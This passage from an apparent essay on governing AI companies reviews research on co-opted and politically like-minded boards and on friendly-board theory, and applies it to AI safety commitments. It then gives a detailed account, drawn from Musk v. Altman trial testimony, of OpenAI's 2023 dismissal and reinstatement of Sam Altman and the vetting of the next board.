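Coles and colleagues found that the link between poor returns and dismissal of the chief executive almost disappeared on boards made up entirely of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined under the current chief executive. Overall board independence explained little once they accounted for co-option, and co-opted independent directors were as lenient as other co-opted directors. Boards where more of the independent directors predated the chief executive were quicker to dismiss him for poor results and paid him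 less.

The dismissal result is the most relevant to a safety promise, because a board that won't dismiss a chief executive has little else to threaten them with if they disobey. But the result is less reliable than "two-thirds" suggests. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so the study counts any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which surely includes some people who left willingly. Such departures happened in only 2.5% of company-years. The investment result disappeared when the authors compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

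Co-option could also result from something else, such as a chief executive so successful that the board lets him choose his colleagues. Coles and colleagues tested for this using the 2002 listing rules, which were supposed to make boards tougher by requiring an independent majority. Companies without one had to appoint new directors, who by definition joined under the current chief executive. The rules therefore increased co-option at these companies for reasons unrelated to how well they were run, and the results were largely the same.

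Protection from dismissal can also be useful. *The bright side of co-opted boards* reports that companies with more co-opted independent directors innovate more, and attributes this to managers worrying less about losing their jobs if an experiment fails. The chief executive of an AI company who delays a launch and loses customers to a rival may need the same protection. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) find that co-opted boards also adopt more defences against takeovers. They consider this a drawback because it removes a source of outside discipline. But the defences might benefit the public if the outsiders would have replaced a cautious management with a hasty one.

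The measure works badly at a company whose founder still runs it, such as Meta, because every director joined after the chief executive. Anthropic's founding chief executive is also still in office, so directors elected by its trust would count as co-opted even if he had no part in choosing them. At such companies, outsiders have to find out who picked each director.

### Political similarity and weaker oversight

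Appointment dates say nothing about what directors believe. Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014), in *Birds of a feather*, came closer by using political donations, which American law makes public. They compared the political orientation of the chief executive with that of the independent directors at 2,695 American corporations from 1996 to 2009. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, later used the same index and set out its formula. Each person gets a score:

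Score = (R − D) / (R + D)

R and D are the amounts the person gave to Republican and Democratic recipients in the last election cycle. The score is 1 for someone who gave only to Republicans and −1 for someone who gave only to Democrats. The similarity between the chief executive and the board is then

Similarity = 1 − |chief executive's score − directors' average score| / 2

For example, a chief executive who gave $8,000 to Republicans and $2,000 to Democrats scores 0.6. If the independent directors average −0.2, similarity is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index can mislead because it uses the directors' average. A chief executive who splits his donations evenly has a similarity of 1 with a board of half committed Republicans and half committed Democrats, even though none of the directors splits donations evenly.

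Lee and colleagues found that greater political similarity between the board and the chief executive was associated with lower company valuations and operating profits. Politically similar boards were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance, and they tied his pay less closely to results. Their companies were also more likely to commit accounting fraud. Harvard Business Review's *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (2014) estimates that a small increase in similarity raises the marginal probability of a high-profile fraud by 3%. It adds that the effects were strongest on small boards that dealt with the chief executive often, a description that fits many start-up boards.

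The fraud result is the most relevant to safety commitments. Share value can fall for many reasons, but accounting fraud means that a company told outsiders something false about itself and its board didn't stop it. A company that misreports a safety test would do much the same.

The study checks the main alternative explanations for its results. People with similar politics may also resemble each other in age or background, but other measures of similarity and diversity within the board did not account for the results. A company in a strongly Republican area may have few Democrats to choose from, but local politics and the local supply of directors did not account for the results either. Finally, executives may donate to whoever is in power to win favours, in which case donations would reveal little about their beliefs. The study presents evidence that the donations do reflect beliefs.

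Even so, these findings are correlations. Chief executives and boards choose each other, and a chief executive who expects a few bad years has good reason to want sympathetic directors. Similarity between them would then be correlated with poor results without having caused them.

### Why a chief executive tells a friendly board more

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, explains why shareholders might want some directors who agree with the chief executive. In its model, a company has to choose a project, and the chief executive may be the only one who knows which projects are feasible. The board has expertise that would help to pick the best one, but it can't apply that expertise unless it knows which projects are feasible.

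If the chief executive shares what he knows, he gets better advice, which he likes. But an informed board also intervenes more, because it has more to gain from imposing its own choice, and he dislikes losing control. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower's remark that a formal vote to overrule a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him. He tells the board what he knows if

A ≥ I × s × (b − s)

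Here A is the value of better advice, b is the value the chief executive places on staying in control, and I is the board's independence, meaning how readily it intervenes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number s is the uncertainty that remains after the board advises him. I × s is the extra probability that the board takes the decision away from him once it is informed. His loss when the board takes control is b − s rather than b because, if the board is going to decide anyway, he would prefer it to be informed.

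If the chief executive's taste in projects differs from the shareholders' by 0.05 in the model's units, A is about 0.067 and s is about 0.016. A chief executive who values control at 4 will then tell any board everything, while one who values it at 10 will withhold information if I is above about 0.42. Shareholders with the second chief executive may do best to choose a board just friendly enough that he still shares what he knows. If he values control extremely highly, that board would have to be so friendly that shareholders may prefer a fully independent one, even though he would tell it nothing.

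In this version, a friendly board is reluctant to intervene but wants what the shareholders want. Adams and Ferreira also consider a board that partly shares the chief executive's taste in projects. The probability that it takes over the decision is

I × (s + (g − h)²)

where g is how far his preferences lie from the shareholders' and h is how far the board's do in the same direction. As h approaches g, the board's advice improves, because it has less reason to slant what it tells him. But it intervenes less often, and when it does, it chooses a project further from the one shareholders want. When h equals g, it never intervenes.

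This matches the difference between a director's loyalty and a director's beliefs. Agnes Rourke, the invented epidemiologist who revered the chief executive, has a low I. A director who is as keen on launching as the chief executive has a high h. Both will probably hear more from him than a sceptic would, but neither is likely to stop him.

### Bad news and share-price crashes

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for evidence that chief executives tell like-minded boards more. They reasoned that if a chief executive admits early that a project is failing, the board can sell it or shut it down before it causes a large loss. If he hides it, the bad news comes out all at once and the share price crashes. So they measured how strongly each company's daily share returns were skewed towards sharp falls, using 26,228 company-years from the two decades to 2019.

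Politically similar boards were associated with lower crash risk, but the effect was tiny. A one-standard-deviation rise in similarity was associated with a fall of 2.3% to 2.5% of a standard deviation in crash risk, depending on the measure. The authors ask readers to focus more on the direction than the size, since serious bad news is rare and acting on it in time can still matter a great deal.

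To test whether the link was causal, the paper uses the expansion of Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative-leaning owner of local television stations. When Sinclair bought a station, directors living nearby shifted their donations towards Republicans, while chief executives did not noticeably shift theirs. The purchase therefore brought some boards closer to their chief executives and moved others away, for reasons that probably had little to do with the companies. Using only these shifts, the paper again finds that similarity lowered crash risk. However, Sinclair moved the average director by only 0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper calls this large because it is 74% of the directors' average score, but that average is close to zero.

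Three further results suggest that better information was the reason. Independent directors usually make less money than executives when they trade their own company's shares, presumably because they know less. When the directors' politics were similar to the chief executive's, their trades made more money and the gap with the chief executive narrowed. Companies with politically similar boards were also more likely to sell acquisitions that had gone badly and to write down assets that were losing money. This evidence is circumstantial, because nobody observed the conversations between directors and chief executives, but the results are quite consistent with one another. Similarity in age, sex, race, work experience or location had no comparable effect on crash risk.

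### When a friendly board helps

Dasgupta and colleagues confirm the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues. In their full sample, similarity between directors and the chief executive was associated with lower Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets. The apparent conflict between the two papers comes from what happens to a chief executive who keeps quiet and is found out.

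In an example with invented numbers, a chief executive learns that a project has a 60% chance of ending in a large loss. Losing his job would be a harm of 10 to him. An unfriendly board would dismiss him on hearing the news, while a friendly one would only embarrass him, a harm of 2. If the loss happens, strong outside shareholders will force him out whatever the board thinks of him, but weak ones will let a friendly board keep him.

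| Board | Outside shareholders | Cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly | Strong or weak | 10 | At most 6 | Keeps quiet |
| Friendly | Strong | 2 | 6 | Tells the board |
| Friendly | Weak | 2 | 0 | Keeps quiet |

The chief executive admits problems only if the board is friendly and outsiders are not, and the data fit this pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues measured the strength of outside shareholders by how much of the company large institutions owned and how many legal provisions protected its managers. Where outside shareholders were weak, boards similar to the chief executive shielded poor performers, similarity did not reduce crash risk, and the company was worth less. Similar boards did not shield poor performers where outside shareholders were strong, and crash risk fell.

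Studies of personal ties reach similar conclusions. *External Networking* finds that companies whose directors have more connections to the chief executive are worth less and make worse acquisitions. Their merger bids destroyed $473 million of shareholder value on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. These losses occurred mainly where shareholders had weak rights.

This is only weak support for friendly boards, though. With strong outsiders, the loss of value from political similarity disappeared, but there was no gain. The benefit of hearing bad news earlier seems at best to have offset the weaker monitoring.

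### How boards come to agree

A chief executive can end up with a like-minded board without choosing all the directors, because some of those who disagree leave. Busenbark, Bundy and Chin (2023), in *Director departure following political ideology (in)congruence with an incoming CEO*, found that directors were more likely to leave if their politics differed from a new chief executive's and more likely to stay if their politics matched. According to Fortune (2023), the study covered S&P 500 companies, and the urge to leave was much stronger than the urge to stay, though the researchers call that comparison preliminary.

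These departures are a problem because, according to the work on co-option, directors who predate a chief executive monitor him best. Those who disagree with him are the most likely of this group to resign, and each resignation opens a seat that he can help to fill. A company that had carefully chosen a board of varied opinions could lose much of that variety after one change of chief executive, without anybody deciding to remove it.

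Dasgupta and colleagues found that the average similarity between chief executives and independent directors rose from 0.72 in 2000 to 0.85 in 2019. Executives also seem to be growing more alike. Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2022), in *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, used voter registrations instead of donations and found that American executives increasingly work alongside members of their own party. *Selection or Socialization* (2025) followed executive teams at 823 companies and found that teams under strongly partisan chief executives became more alike and more extreme.

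Hudson and Morgan (2022), in *Ideological homophily in board composition and interlock networks*, however, found that directors on the same board became less alike at 408 large companies between 2000 and 2020. The change came from conservative boards, while liberal directors increasingly sat with other liberals. Both findings can be true because Hudson and Morgan compared directors with each other, whereas the similarity index compares their average with the chief executive. If the chief executive is a moderate, a board can spread out to both sides while its average moves closer to the chief executive's position.

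In the newest study of performance, *CEO-Board Political Alignment and Firm Performance*, Grabowski, Robichaud and Wangrow (2025) combined donation data with surveys of chief executives and found that companies did worse when the board shared the chief executive's politics. The decline was smaller under chief executives who believed that results depend mainly on their own actions. The authors argue that groups of similar people consider fewer points of view and share less information that doesn't fit what they already think.

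Friendly boards have been found to hear more bad news, but they could hear about every problem the chief executive recognises and still miss one that neither he nor the directors would recognise. A chief executive knows that a failing acquisition is bad news and only has to decide whether to mention it. An odd result in a safety test, however, may not look like bad news to people who share the same assumptions.

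### From party politics to AI risk

Political donations are a poor guide to beliefs about AI. Two members of the same party can disagree completely about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The studies are useful only if a shared view of AI risk affects a board roughly as a shared party does. It might, since that view shapes the friendships and careers of some people in the industry as much as party shapes other people's. But similarity in age, race and work experience had no effect on crash risk, so it isn't safe to assume that every shared trait has the same effect as party.

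The results of these studies also depend on whether directors agree with the chief executive, not on any particular belief. A board chosen for caution is a friendly board under a cautious chief executive but an unfriendly one under a chief executive who wants speed, whom it will monitor more closely and probably hear less from. If a company screens its directors for caution and later changes its chief executive, the same directors may therefore act as a quite different board.

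A bigger problem is that the studies measure what is good for shareholders, which often isn't good for the public. Sometimes it is, because an AI disaster bad enough to kill people would presumably crash the developer's share price too. When a chief executive admits that an acquisition is failing, the company can sell it and save money, so powerful shareholders want him to speak up. But when he reports that a model has failed a test for biological weapons, the company has to delay the release and lose sales to keep its safety commitment, and most of the people protected by the delay own no shares. The same shareholders might be happy not to hear about the test.

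So strong shareholders can't be relied on to make a friendly board work for safety the way they do for crash risk. Someone else would have to penalize the chief executive for silence, for instance a regulator or court that would hold him responsible if the danger came to light after release. Otherwise he is in the position shown in the last row of the table, where the expected penalty for silence is zero, and he will tell directors little, even if he likes and agrees with them.

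A director can also agree with what the chief executive says about safety without checking what he does, as Rourke probably would. Suppose the chief executive in practice favours launching whenever the tests leave any room for doubt. In Adams and Ferreira's model, how often a board intervenes depends on the gap between its preferences and his, g − h, and both sides know its size. But Rourke thinks the gap is zero, so she monitors him no more closely than a director who really shared his preferences would. He knows it is large, so he has good reason to be careful about what he tells her. The company then has both the weak monitoring of a friendly board and the poor information of an unfriendly one. Screening for caution could easily produce such directors, because it is much easier to find out what a candidate thinks about AI than whether she would doubt someone who shares her opinions.

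Adams and Ferreira conclude that making a board more independent is not enough unless it also gets better access to information. If the people who ran safety tests reported the results directly to the directors, the chief executive's comfort with the board would matter less, and a company could appoint more sceptical directors. Adams and Ferreira point out that directors who spend little time at a company may not know what they ought to have received, which could make it hard to punish a chief executive for withholding results. A director's legal right to inspect the company's records is limited in the same way, because she has to know that there was a test before she can ask to see the result. OpenAI's directors learned late even of product launches.

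## Enforcing a board's decision against the chief executive at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two of its directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on social media. A year later they and two colleagues fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. Much is known about those five days because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, though nearly all had money or a reputation at stake.

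### Four votes out of six

Six people sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three did not work there. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner, who joined in late 2021, works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that she spends more time there on the "catastrophic risks" of AI than on anything else.

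Toner and McCauley both had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders. Sutskever, who was not part of the movement, co-led OpenAI's research on keeping future AI systems under human control. So three of the four directors who fired Altman had some professional or personal commitment to AI safety.

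Much less is on record about who picked the directors. The nonprofit's board filled its own vacancies. Altman personally invited at least one director, Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and served from 2020 to 2023. When she disclosed in 2022 that Musk was the father of her children, the board decided she could stay. None of this suggests that anybody systematically screened directors for their views on AI. It also mattered little in this case whether a director had joined before or after Altman became chief executive in 2019. McCauley joined before and Toner after, so only Toner of the two counts as a co-opted director, but both voted to dismiss him.

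Little evidence has emerged of disputes over adding directors, but there is good evidence of a dispute over removing one. In October 2023 Toner co-authored a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman told her he was concerned because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever remembered the paper mainly for praising Anthropic. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave and had supported the idea at least at one point. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman also falsely told another director that McCauley intended to remove Toner.

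Within weeks Sutskever and Toner were voting together. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That changed when several directors left in quick succession, for reasons he could no longer remember. Zilis, who considered Altman a friend, was one of those who left in 2023. The four votes to remove Altman were the smallest possible majority on a board of six. If two more of his allies had been on the board, the vote would have been tied, regardless of what the four directors who voted to remove him believed about AI.

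### The case against Altman

The board explained publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Many examples came out later at the trial.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) records that she described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single offence. Her concerns included Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of the board's procedures. The ChatGPT launch hadn't surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but it convinced her that Altman didn't want to help the directors oversee him. Zilis said the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch.

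Altman's account of the launch is different. According to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, he called ChatGPT a "research preview" built on existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release itself. His defense has some merit, since almost nobody in November 2022 expected the product to matter so much. But it leaves Altman to decide what was important enough to report to the directors who were supposed to oversee him.

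McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives. She had joined the board believing that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could protect it from investor pressure. The structure worked only if the people running the company kept the board informed, and by late 2023, she said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

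The directors worked around this problem by relying on two of Altman's subordinates. Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). One of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, and Sutskever produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, because he thought that if Altman learned of their discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

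Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. She had heard one allegation, about Altman's previous job, from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap whether it was accurate. He said it "didn't occur to" him to speak to people named in the memo. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he recalled no discussion with the directors about interviewing them. He didn't retract his view of Altman, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

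The board had therefore come to depend on Murati for information instead of the chief executive. She was well placed to know, but she was also in an ongoing dispute with Altman about how he managed her. Her evidence may well have been accurate, but the directors had little way of telling, and they were about to act on it in public.

### How far this was a safety decision

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release, and several of the complaints against Altman concerned it. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that OpenAI's directors found out afterwards. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the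 review. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

If Altman did mislead colleagues about a safety review, he undermined the company's safety commitments. A company that promises to test its models breaks its word if it skips the test, even if the model turns out to be harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofits, argued similarly that a board can't accept such conduct when safety is part of the organisation's mission. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, had the facts right. Sutskever's memo included the allegation about the lawyers, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

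Most of the other evidence suggests that the board did not fire Altman over safety. Murati, whose complaints did much to persuade the board, said they were "completely management related". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes in detail her list of grievances from September 2022, which was about constant panic, shifting priorities and Altman going behind her back. At the trial she complained that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). Sutskever's memo had sections on how Altman set executives against one another. After an outside law firm investigated the firing, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the cause had been a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of its products, and that Altman's conduct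 had not required his removal.

A text message that Murati sent Altman during the crisis complicates this. She told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply didn't want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). If she reported their views correctly, at least some of the directors were thinking about who should control a much more powerful technology later on, as well as whether Altman had kept them informed. But the message was her summary, sent at around 2:30 a.m. to the man they had fired, and by then she wanted him back.

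The directors were probably trying to make sure they got reliable information. They had concluded that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, and that dismissing him was the only remedy. No dangerous system was awaiting release, and nobody had proposed a delay. The case is therefore good evidence about whether a board can enforce a dismissal, but rather weak evidence about whether it could have enforced a delay. The employees who rallied to Altman might have behaved differently if the directors had shown them that a system had failed a test for biological weapons risk.

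### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, and they told her that night. They didn't consult Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. On Friday Murati telephoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was dismissed, by video call at noon. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Within hours he resigned from the company, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few others. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

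By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had a new subsidiary ready to register on Monday morning so that it could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. The same weekend, Toner told her fellow directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. Sutskever didn't know which company had approached the other. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead Anthropic, and was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

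OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. When questioned, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

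On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati had spent part of the day messaging Altman about how to get him reinstated. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday hundreds of employees threatened to follow him there unless the board gave way. Murati's name came first on their letter, which Sutskever also signed. Sutskever later called his change of sides a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman was returning under a new board.

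### Why the decision was so cheap to reverse

Nobody outside the board had the legal power to overrule it. Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its partners and any merger or dissolution, but no board seat and no say in who ran the company. The directors could have stayed as long as they liked, but they resigned because the staff and Microsoft had made it likely that they would soon have nothing left to oversee.

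The staff letter was the most visible threat. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 signatories out of about 700, while Field reports more than 750, so either people kept signing or the first count was too low. By either count, nearly all the staff signed. But the credibility of a threat to resign depends on the employees' alternatives, and OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose because many held shares they would forfeit by leaving before a set date.

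Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees let them sign the letter threatening to quit without much fear of losing money if they had to follow through. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would give up. That is about $33 million each if spread evenly over 750 people, though the real distribution was surely very uneven. The offer probably did more than anything else that week to make the board's decision easier to override.

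Investors' stakes mattered because they gave Microsoft a reason to offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's investment carried no voting rights, so on its own it would have let Nadella do little more than complain. He called hiring the staff "definitely not my preferred thing", but he feared that they would otherwise go to a competitor. Hiring them would cost Microsoft nearly twice what it had already invested, while reversing the board's decision would cost it nothing and protect its investment.

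The board was also easier to override because it said so little. People may hesitate to defy a board that explains itself, because they could look bad later if its reasons were good. OpenAI's directors had a long memo but gave the public one sentence. Nadella said he never received a more specific explanation. Murati thought the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could make the decision look legitimate. This exasperated Toner, since Murati's own complaints had done much to bring about the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

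If Murati had told her staff on Friday what she had told Sutskever, some of them might have hesitated. But the directors could hardly publish her screenshots without her agreement, and they had given her less than a day to get used to the idea.

Staff also objected to the board's concerns less strongly than the letter suggests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI risks at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed it only because she feared that everybody would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. An employee or director who cared only about safety could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. Threatening to move a company's researchers to a less cautious owner works particularly well on people who care where the research is done. Directors chosen for their caution may therefore be easier to defeat this way than directors who would be content to see the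 company fail.

### Vetting the next board

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Earlier releases of the thread concealed most of the names. GeekWire published those names in 2026, when Nadella testified.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but Nadella pointed out that Gordon had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. The group discussed 14 people, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Most had run or helped run large companies, such as Xerox, Airbnb, LinkedIn and Netflix. The few exceptions included a co-chair of Human Rights Watch and Sue Desmond-Hellmann,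 a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella proposed and who later joined the board. Smith praised one candidate as "solid, thoughtful, calm" and another as "firm, practical".

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He thought the challenge was to find directors with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

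This was commercial screening. Companies normally keep people with ties to competitors off their boards, and OpenAI might well have rejected a former Google executive on its own. But the test here was whether a candidate had ties to *Microsoft's* competitors, and this board was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of any investor's. Nobody in the thread seems to have rejected a candidate for worrying about AI. The participants wanted steadiness and business experience, and didn't think to look for anything else. Campbell noticed the result, and told the jury that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

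Nadella responded to the suggestion that Microsoft had picked the board by saying that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's proposals. There is some support for both claims. Altman asked for the suggestions and didn't always take the advice. He proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive who would handle the investigation into the firing; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too great a risk, but Summers still joined the board.

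Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with it", and later promised them "a long-term configuration you can really depend on", which suggests that he did not feel free to disregard their opinions. The outgoing directors could also have disregarded Microsoft in theory, but Microsoft had offered jobs to their entire staff. GeekWire's description of Microsoft's role as a "shadow veto" seems about right, though the veto covered only some candidates and gave Microsoft no power to appoint directors.

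The outgoing directors won some concessions in return for resigning. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Altman also accepted Summers with evident reluctance ("it's bullshit but i want to save this") and had to submit to an investigation. His exclusion from the board lasted only a few months, and he rejoined it in 2024. Zilis complained at the trial that the investigators never told the public what had really happened.

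### Beliefs, inexperience and the odds against any board

Nadella blamed inexperience and called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters", and at the trial he criticised the legal advice they had accepted. The record mostly supports these criticisms. The directors didn't interview the witnesses named in their own memo or prepare their largest investor. They appointed an interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, and replaced her within two days.

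Both men had an interest in saying so, however. Microsoft was a defendant in the case. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also written the unchecked memo himself. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the haste, either. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have crushed any discussion he heard about, each additional interview increased the risk that there would be no vote. It isn't obvious how even an experienced board could have kept its plans secret while also preparing a thorough case and gathering allies.

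One could also blame the directors' beliefs. Toner's remark about the mission, if Sutskever remembered it correctly, was the kind that frightens employees and investors, and interest in merging with Anthropic looks odd in directors who were supposed to protect OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer clearly wanted to suggest divided loyalties. She asked Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's link to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. Critics of screening for belief could reasonably conclude that such directors are too willing to sacrifice the company.

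But this explains the events of the weekend better than the vote to dismiss Altman. Sutskever started the process, and he had recently wanted Toner off the board and strongly opposed the merger. D'Angelo, who also signed, had no particular reputation for worrying about AI. Many of the complaints came from executives who objected to Altman's management. A board with no particular concern about AI might have dismissed him for the same reasons after receiving the same memo, though it would probably have called Microsoft first. The directors' convictions may have made them more willing to act, but they still gave in, even after Toner had reportedly contemplated the company's destruction.

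A third view is that no board could have won, because skilled researchers can leave and a rich investor can hire them, whatever the directors' experience or beliefs. Rogoff similarly conceded that independence gives central banks little protection against a unanimous legislature. That argument is hard to apply to OpenAI because its staff weren't unanimous to begin with. The chief scientist and Murati, the chief technology officer, had spent months documenting their distrust of Altman, and by Monday both had signed the letter to bring him back. Murati testified that his failings as a manager persisted after his return, so she hadn't changed her mind about those, but she had concluded that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

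Inexperience therefore seems a better explanation than ideology for how fast the board collapsed. It is much less clear that a well-prepared board would have prevailed. If the directors had spoken to the witnesses, published a detailed account and secured Murati's public support, they might have split the staff and kept Altman out, or at least got better terms. But Microsoft could still have made its $25 billion offer to everyone who wanted to leave. To hold out against that, the directors would have needed many employees to be so convinced the dismissal was right that they would turn down a guaranteed job with their colleagues.

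### Musk v. Altman

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the organisation towards profit, that they had enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped. He sought up to $134 billion. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified.

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours of deliberation, finding that he had sued after the three-year limit (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict immediately, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too because it depended on the charitable trust claim. The jurors did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff,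 according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The court therefore didn't decide how OpenAI should be governed. It also didn't decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, and Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that OpenAI's own lead lawyer acknowledged this. *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that the ruling creates no formal precedent. The deadline for suing matters to anyone who hopes courts will enforce such promises, because outsiders often learn what happened inside a company years later. Much of the evidence about the 2023 firing, for example, became public only through this lawsuit.

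Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). Even if he wins a new trial, it will be about what OpenAI's founders did with a charity's assets. The jury was never asked whether the four directors were right to dismiss Altman, or whether Microsoft should have had any part in choosing their successors.

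## How mission-minded boards lose their mission over time

OpenAI's directors lost their fight with Altman in five days. A board can also lose its mission without a fight, over ten or twenty years, as the people who cared about it leave one at a time and people with other priorities replace them. Researchers call this mission drift, in which other aims, usually commercial ones, gradually displace an organisation's stated mission. They have mostly studied it in hybrid organisations, which pursue both a social mission and commercial income. An AI company that sells powerful models while promising to protect the public from them is such a hybrid.

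### How a mission drifts

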